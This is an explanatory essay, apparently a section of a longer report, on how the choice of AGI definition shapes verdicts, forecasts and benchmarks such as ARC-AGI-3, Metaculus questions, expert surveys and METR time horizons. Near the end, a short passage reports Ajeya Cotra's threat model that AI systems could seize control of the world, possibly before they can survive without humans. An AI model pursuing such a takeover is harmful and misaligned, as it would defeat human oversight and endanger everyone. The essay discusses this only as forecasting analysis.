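### The "AGI era"

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created around that time. He added, "I think it might be about this model." In the same month, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

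The foundation that ran the test was more cautious. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model they had ever tested and emphasised how efficiently it learned. But in its report, the foundation says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

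These statements are consistent. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Learning a few dozen short games is much better evidence of this ability than skill at one familiar game. But it doesn't show whether Astra could learn a job over several months, or learn from customers who contradict one another. Aguilera Briones warned before Astra's release that tests of this kind may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

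Astra's other results give that warning some support. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its ARC-AGI-3 score with the same harness was eight times as high. It did better than Sol on long office projects but worse on customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A large improvement in general learning might be expected to help with all of these, so the mixed results are a reason to doubt that Astra made one. They don't refute it, because most such tests measure finished skill, which Chollet's definition deliberately separates from learning, and Artificial Analysis replaced that version of its index with a harder one the next day.

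The earlier models' low scores are also open to question. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, which appeared in November, argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. Language models receive each picture as a grid of numbers, which a person would also find hard to read. The foundation had rejected this explanation because Claude Opus 4.6 could play some games very well with the Duke harness. Those results show that the model could read those games, but the games on which it still scored 0% may have been harder to read. If perception explains much of the early failure, scores have risen since March partly because models have become better at reading grids, not only at learning.

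Some critics accused OpenAI of reporting its scores selectively. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published announcement gave 99.9%. Both figures appear in the foundation's table, the first for maximum reasoning effort and the second for high, so OpenAI may have switched to the better one. The choice makes little difference here, because Astra scored above 96% with the adapter at all six settings.

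### Is a new version a new goalpost?

ARC-AGI has had three versions, and the foundation says in its testing policy that it releases a new one roughly every year. It describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". The foundation called its data on human players the "receipt" for its claim that AGI didn't exist yet, but it didn't accept that AGI had arrived when Astra matched those players. An AI company may see this as a test it can't pass.

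But this asymmetry follows from the definition. If AGI must be able to learn every skill a human can, then one skill that people learn easily and a machine can't is enough to show that the machine isn't AGI. Success at one set of tasks isn't enough to show that it is. The foundation says it announced when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't add this condition after Astra passed.

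In 2019, when no machine was close to solving his puzzles, Chollet already worried that there were too few of them, that they might overlap, and that nobody had shown that success at them predicted success at other tasks. He suggested that a better test would let the test-taker try things and get feedback, as ARC-AGI-3 later did.

The foundation later found signs that companies' models had in effect practised for the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, its instructions didn't mention the test or explain which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still used the right colours, for example treating 3 as green, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. A developer can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. The test was supposed to rule out skill that comes from large amounts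 of training data. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether models with high scores on ARC-AGI-1 can reuse the rules they find in closely related puzzles.

The critics in this case had reasons to distrust the old tests besides machines having passed them, so replacing the tests was mostly a correction. The change to the human baseline supports this, because it raised AI scores slightly instead of lowering them.

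But the tests can't show how AI compares with people overall. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". It tried 414 games on people and kept 135, leaving out those that too few people could solve. Nobody made a matching set of games that are easy for AI and hard for humans. A low score on such a test shows that AI lacks some human abilities, but not how many, or how long they will take to develop.

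The next version may be harder to defend, because the foundation is considering testing open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Most people have never made an important invention, and even fewer could improve an AI system. If ordinary people can't pass the new test, a machine that fails it may still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can. The test might be very useful for other purposes, but citing that failure as proof that AGI hasn't arrived would raise the standard for AGI above what ordinary people can do.

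## What the choice of definition does to forecasts and measures of progress

The same AI systems can count as AGI under one definition but not another. The table shows whether the systems of 2026 meet each of seven definitions from earlier sections.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Threshold | Test conditions | Who decides | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing people's views in a text chat | Laypeople up to champion debaters | Any reliable lead | No limit on length or speed | Researchers | AGI |
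| Turing test | Passing as human in a typed chat | The human witness | Judges can't reliably pick the human | 5 to 15 minutes, lay judges | The judges | AGI, if given a persona |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks | An individual human | Roughly human level | Open | Open | AGI, in their view |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Presumably people who do the work | Outperforms them | "Highly autonomous" | Formerly OpenAI's board | Not AGI if whole jobs count; arguable for separate computer tasks |
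| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Most cognitive tasks | Skilled adults | 50th percentile | Open | Open | Unclear without a list of tasks |
| A Definition of AGI | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | 100 points out of 100 | No external tools in memory tests | Anyone who runs the published tasks | No current score; GPT-5 had 57 in 2025 |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can | People in general | As efficiently as a human | So far, only puzzles and short games | The foundation | Not AGI, despite 99.9% on its games |

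Current systems clearly qualify as AGI only under definitions that cover a single skill or, in the case of Chen and colleagues, rely on an overall judgement. Broader definitions often yield no verdict because nobody has listed the tasks or published scores for the latest systems.

### One claim under five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones examined a kind of claim that was common between 2023 and 2025, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. He sorted existing definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and applied each family to the claim:

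- Task performance: the claim passes, provided that one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough.
- Economic value: no verdict, because the claim comes with no evidence that AI can replace workers across the economy.
- Levels of capability: the claim fails, because Google DeepMind's scheme rated the systems only as Emerging.
- Psychological test batteries: the claim fails, mainly because the systems lacked long-term memory.
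- Learning efficiency: the claim fails, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

He also considered a sixth position, which holds that no single definition is possible or desirable, and which therefore gives no verdict.

The claim's low score, one pass out of five, depends on how he sorted the definitions. As a check, he regrouped them into two families, one based on output and one based on the ability behind it. The claim then passed under one family and failed under the other.

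He alone worded the claim, chose the definitions, devised the grading criteria and assigned the grades, and he says nobody has checked whether other people would assign the same ones. His evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus now expect the top ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be about 96.5%, so a failure based on a score of 24% is weak evidence about current systems. The finding about memory may still hold, but we won't know until somebody publishes newer scores.

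His most useful observation, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that combining "a well-educated adult" with "many cognitive tasks" gives a loose definition the authority of a strict one. The first phrase sounds demanding because *A Definition of AGI* uses it for someone with all ten abilities on its list. The second is much less demanding, since the person making the claim can pick the tasks.

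A defender of the claim could reply that some definitions are so strict that no system will meet them for years, however useful it is. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for a looser definition, as long as the people making it do so openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

### Two questions on one forecasting site

People often quote two Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI. The easier one asks about a "weakly general" AI system, and a user of the site, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened it in January 2020. The title originally said "Artificial General Intelligence", so the same forecast was once about AGI and is now about something weaker. According to the original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system must be able to:

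- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
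- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The benchmark is a typical college-educated person, who is supposed to find all of this easy. That seems generous, since three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is even stranger, because a model trained on much of the internet has presumably seen more than ten. It could get every question right and still not qualify.

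The harder question asks about the first "general" AI system, without "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, preserves an older version of the full criteria. The system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions in order to expose the machine;
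- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Here it is enough if "at least some humans" can do each thing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, by March 2026 the question no longer had a 75% minimum for each subject, only a required average. If there were ten subjects, a system could now score 100% in nine and zero in the tenth and still pass, though the question's title hadn't changed. The edit probably didn't move the forecast much, because the robot requirement is likely to be the hardest part.

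Both questions require a unified system rather than a bundle of separate programs. The system must, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question. A developer could still meet this requirement by training one model specifically on the listed tasks, even if the model wasn't much good at anything else. A confident and credible statement by the developers can also settle either question, so a company could in principle decide a forecast about its own product.

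In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Users of the same site made both forecasts at the same time, so most of the three-year gap probably comes from the criteria. A year earlier, Anthony's page showed medians of 17 October 2027 and June 2033. Over that year, the median for the general system moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for the weakly general system moved only six weeks earlier. Forecasters also placed a quarter of the probability for the weakly general system before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may think that an existing system qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

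80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls the harder definition both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags, so an AI could do remote office work or help with research long before it could build the car. It is too lax because it requires no long projects or original science, so a system could qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, makes a similar complaint about the adversarial Turing test. Judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and an AI they couldn't spot might have little economic effect if it was too expensive to run or the law restricted its use.

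### A more demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
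- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they give a 20% chance that it doesn't. Combining the medians puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so it would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those dates gives roughly 2057, which is seven years later even though nobody's opinion has changed. This is only an approximation, since a median of many people's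 answers doesn't behave exactly like one person's forecast.

The institute also asked the panel to forecast when more than half of its members would *agree* that such a system existed, rather than when one would exist. That agreement could come later than the system if the evidence was disputed, or earlier if the panel was too easily impressed. There can be good reasons for asking this way. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which criticizes the institute's wording of an earlier question to the same panel, points out that researchers often ask about other people's views to encourage honest answers.

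Even the institute's own article contains two definitions of AGI, so anyone who quotes it has to choose between them. A footnote describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The other definition sets a much lower standard of performance, the 90th percentile, but is stricter about coverage because it requires 90% of the tasks in every occupation, not just the vast majority of tasks overall.

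### The same researchers, 69 years apart

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some predicted "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others predicted "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

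The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. This gap makes little sense if we take the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or would be close to doing so.

Grace and colleagues put the questions to different random groups, so the people in each should have been much alike, and the 69-year gap must come mostly from the questions. We can't tell which difference between the questions caused it. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing a task than replacing a surgeon. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. These may have reminded people how varied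 human work is. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Even with the same definition, forecasts depended on the form of the answer. Some researchers had to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their answers came to 17 years from the survey. Others had to give the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

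The table lists the main forecasts together.

| Event | Who answered | Date of forecast | Median, or year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 1,900 users | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
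| AI Impacts, every task | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

The 2047 dates in two of the rows are answers to different questions. The AI Impacts question included physical tasks and assumed that science would continue without major disruption. The superforecasters were predicting when a vote about office work would go in favour of AGI, assuming it would do so before 2100.

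### Wording or people?

Both the definitions and the respondents vary across the table, so definitions may not explain the whole spread. To measure the effect of wording, we need similar people answering different questions, as in the AI Impacts survey and, less perfectly, on Metaculus. Measuring the effect of who answers requires different people answering the same question at about the same time.

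In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for AGI were only three years apart. The survey also asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. That nine-year difference on an identically worded question is substantial, but much smaller than the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

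Forecasts also vary with the forecaster's background. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same definition as Metaculus in 2022, their median estimate was only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. But they answered before the release of ChatGPT led many people to expect AGI sooner, so we can't attribute the difference from Metaculus to the forecasters alone.

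The 20-year gap between the Metaculus forecast of 2030 and the expert forecast of 2050 has several possible causes, and their effects are hard to separate. The experts' definition is easier to meet in that it requires no robot, but much harder in that it requires near-top performance in every office job. The respondents also differ, and one forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The gap therefore does not show that experts are 20 years more sceptical than Metaculus forecasters.

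Following the same people over time can show whether opinions are changing. FutureSearch tracks researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts under similar definitions, roughly that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. If their forecast dates move, a change of mind is a more likely reason than a change of definition. But these researchers chose to publish and update their forecasts, so they may not be typical of the field.

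### Measures that need no verdict

We can also measure progress without deciding whether anything is AGI. METR's time horizon is probably the best-known example. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

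The time horizon depends on the chosen success rate, even though it has no pass mark. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. An employer who can cheaply check and redo failed work might care about the longer figure. If failures are expensive, even an 80% success rate may be far too low.

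METR's measure becomes inaccurate when models are too good for its tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks long enough for a model to fail, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. The measure therefore can't show whether the best systems of late 2026 are far ahead of Mythos Preview or only a little ahead. It also provides little evidence about work outside software.

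Forecasts of an exact measure can be checked sooner than forecasts of AGI, so mistakes become visible quickly. When the institute's survey began in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview came close to that figure within three weeks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 about 126 points, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. These scores help show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. But no point on the scale stands for human level, so a score of 167 doesn't show whether a model is AGI. Like any total, the index also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are.

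Every index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was for a long time a standard test of whether AI could fix problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, the ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model could lose up to 16 percentage points without making a mistake. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different models by different amounts. A few months later, Epoch AI corrected its own advanced mathematics test, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

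If a definition of AGI had required 95% on SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests could have kept a capable model below the threshold, while a weaker one might have passed by remembering answers. Such errors would require a correction to a graph of progress, but under this definition they could lead people to wrongly conclude that AGI had or hadn't arrived.

Capability profiles, such as the ten separate scores in *A Definition of AGI*, show where a system is weak, which a single number does not. But someone has to keep them up to date, and people soon turn them back into a verdict on whether a system is AGI. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* takes its definition from that paper, by Hendrycks and colleagues, but counts a score above 95% as AGI, while the paper requires 100%. A system with 6 out of 10 for long-term memory storage and full marks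 for everything else would score 96%, so it would be AGI in the Manifold market but not under the paper's definition.

### Milestones tied to consequences

Some forecasters start from an event they are worried about and ask what AI would have to be able to do to cause it. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. This milestone matters because such a system might speed up AI research. It is fairly concrete, but outsiders would largely have to rely on the company to tell them whether it has been reached. A system could also reach it and still be useless as a nurse or a diplomat, so calling that system AGI would be misleading.

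The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky popularised the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition covers what most people care about and doesn't require AI to resemble a human mind, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify. But a change on that scale is easiest to recognise afterwards, so the definition is more useful for deciding what to worry about than for announcing that transformative AI has arrived. Whether AI meets the definition also depends on both what it can do and how people use it.

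In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone. If every human suddenly died, the AI systems could keep their power stations running, repair their buildings, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely. The milestone covers robots, mines and factories as well as software. Cotra chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before they could survive without humans would also destroy themselves.

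Cotra thinks her milestone might be reached within five years of early 2026, and more likely than not within ten. Many people who say that AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. She considers this an advantage of her milestone, since the disagreement was hard to see when everyone used the word "AGI". Still, nobody can run the test, and she expects a long period in which people still do a few jobs and it's hard to say whether the machines need them. She also warns against waiting for her milestone before taking precautions, because AI systems might seize control while still depending on people for physical work.

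### Should we drop the word?

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Milan argues that "AGI" is too poorly specified to be useful, because AI is already superhuman at many things and far below human level at many others. He notices that people now routinely admit this but still discuss when AGI will arrive.

His correspondent Andrew Conner compares AGI to an imaginary 19th-century "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging holes and bending metal, but they are only about as good at washing dishes and can still barely sew clothes. Asking when machines outperformed humans at mechanical tasks would therefore be meaningless, and Conner expects the same to be true of intelligence.

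The analogy is a good argument against announcing a date, but a vague term can still help people anticipate what is coming. The Industrial Revolution was real even though it had no specific date, and someone who had warned about "general machinery" in 1800 would have been roughly right about something important.

Anthony Aguirre accepts, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, that there is no single human level, since people differ enormously and an AI's abilities may be very uneven. But he thinks we still need names for levels of capability, because some of them mark crucial changes in how AI affects society. Several AI companies have also said they intend to build AGI, as METR notes. Critics who gave up the word would find it harder to discuss that aim in terms the public recognises.

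Aguirre distinguishes weak, partial and full AGI. Weak AGI does tasks at an average human level, and his examples, such as Claude 3.5, are already several generations old. Full AGI does essentially everything at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. Under this scheme, a newspaper that reported "AGI is here" could be describing either weak or full AGI, and readers would probably imagine full AGI.

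How much vagueness we can accept in a definition depends on what it is for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions that settle disputes from those that help people communicate, make forecasts, or trigger precautions early. A fire alarm is worth having even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off, but an insurer shouldn't pay out for a house every time the alarm sounds. Similarly, people can reasonably use "AGI" as a loose warning about broadly capable systems and accept some false alarms. But the term is a poor basis for a contract, a law or a forecast, which work better with a specific milestone, such as an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks.

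Loose warnings can also make people stop listening, a risk Todd described. When the economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in 2025, one commenter on Milan's post replied that perhaps Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the 1830s, was AGI too.

### Questions for an arrival claim

Suppose that somebody says, "GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3." A few questions show how much the claim contains:

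1. Which tasks did the system do? It played 55 short video games with fixed rules. It didn't learn a job, manage a project or deal with an angry customer.
2. Which people is it compared with? The baseline covers only people who completed each level, which makes the result more impressive.
3. What score counts as AGI, and who chose it? The claim doesn't name a threshold, and the foundation that runs the test doesn't accept even 100% as proof.
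4. What were the conditions? Astra used a harness that preserved its reasoning. With the standard one, it scored 62.7%.
5. Who is making the claim, and what do they gain from it? An investor in OpenAI deserves more scrutiny than the foundation, which measured the score and declined to call Astra AGI. But the foundation also has an interest, since it plans to release further tests.
6. Could the test be faulty? The games were not public, which makes memorised answers less likely. Astra may still have trained on a great many similar games.
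7. What does the speaker want us to conclude? If the conclusion is that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a capable person, the score is strong evidence for it. If the conclusion is that Astra can replace most office workers, the score is little help, and someone would have to test it on office jobs to find out.
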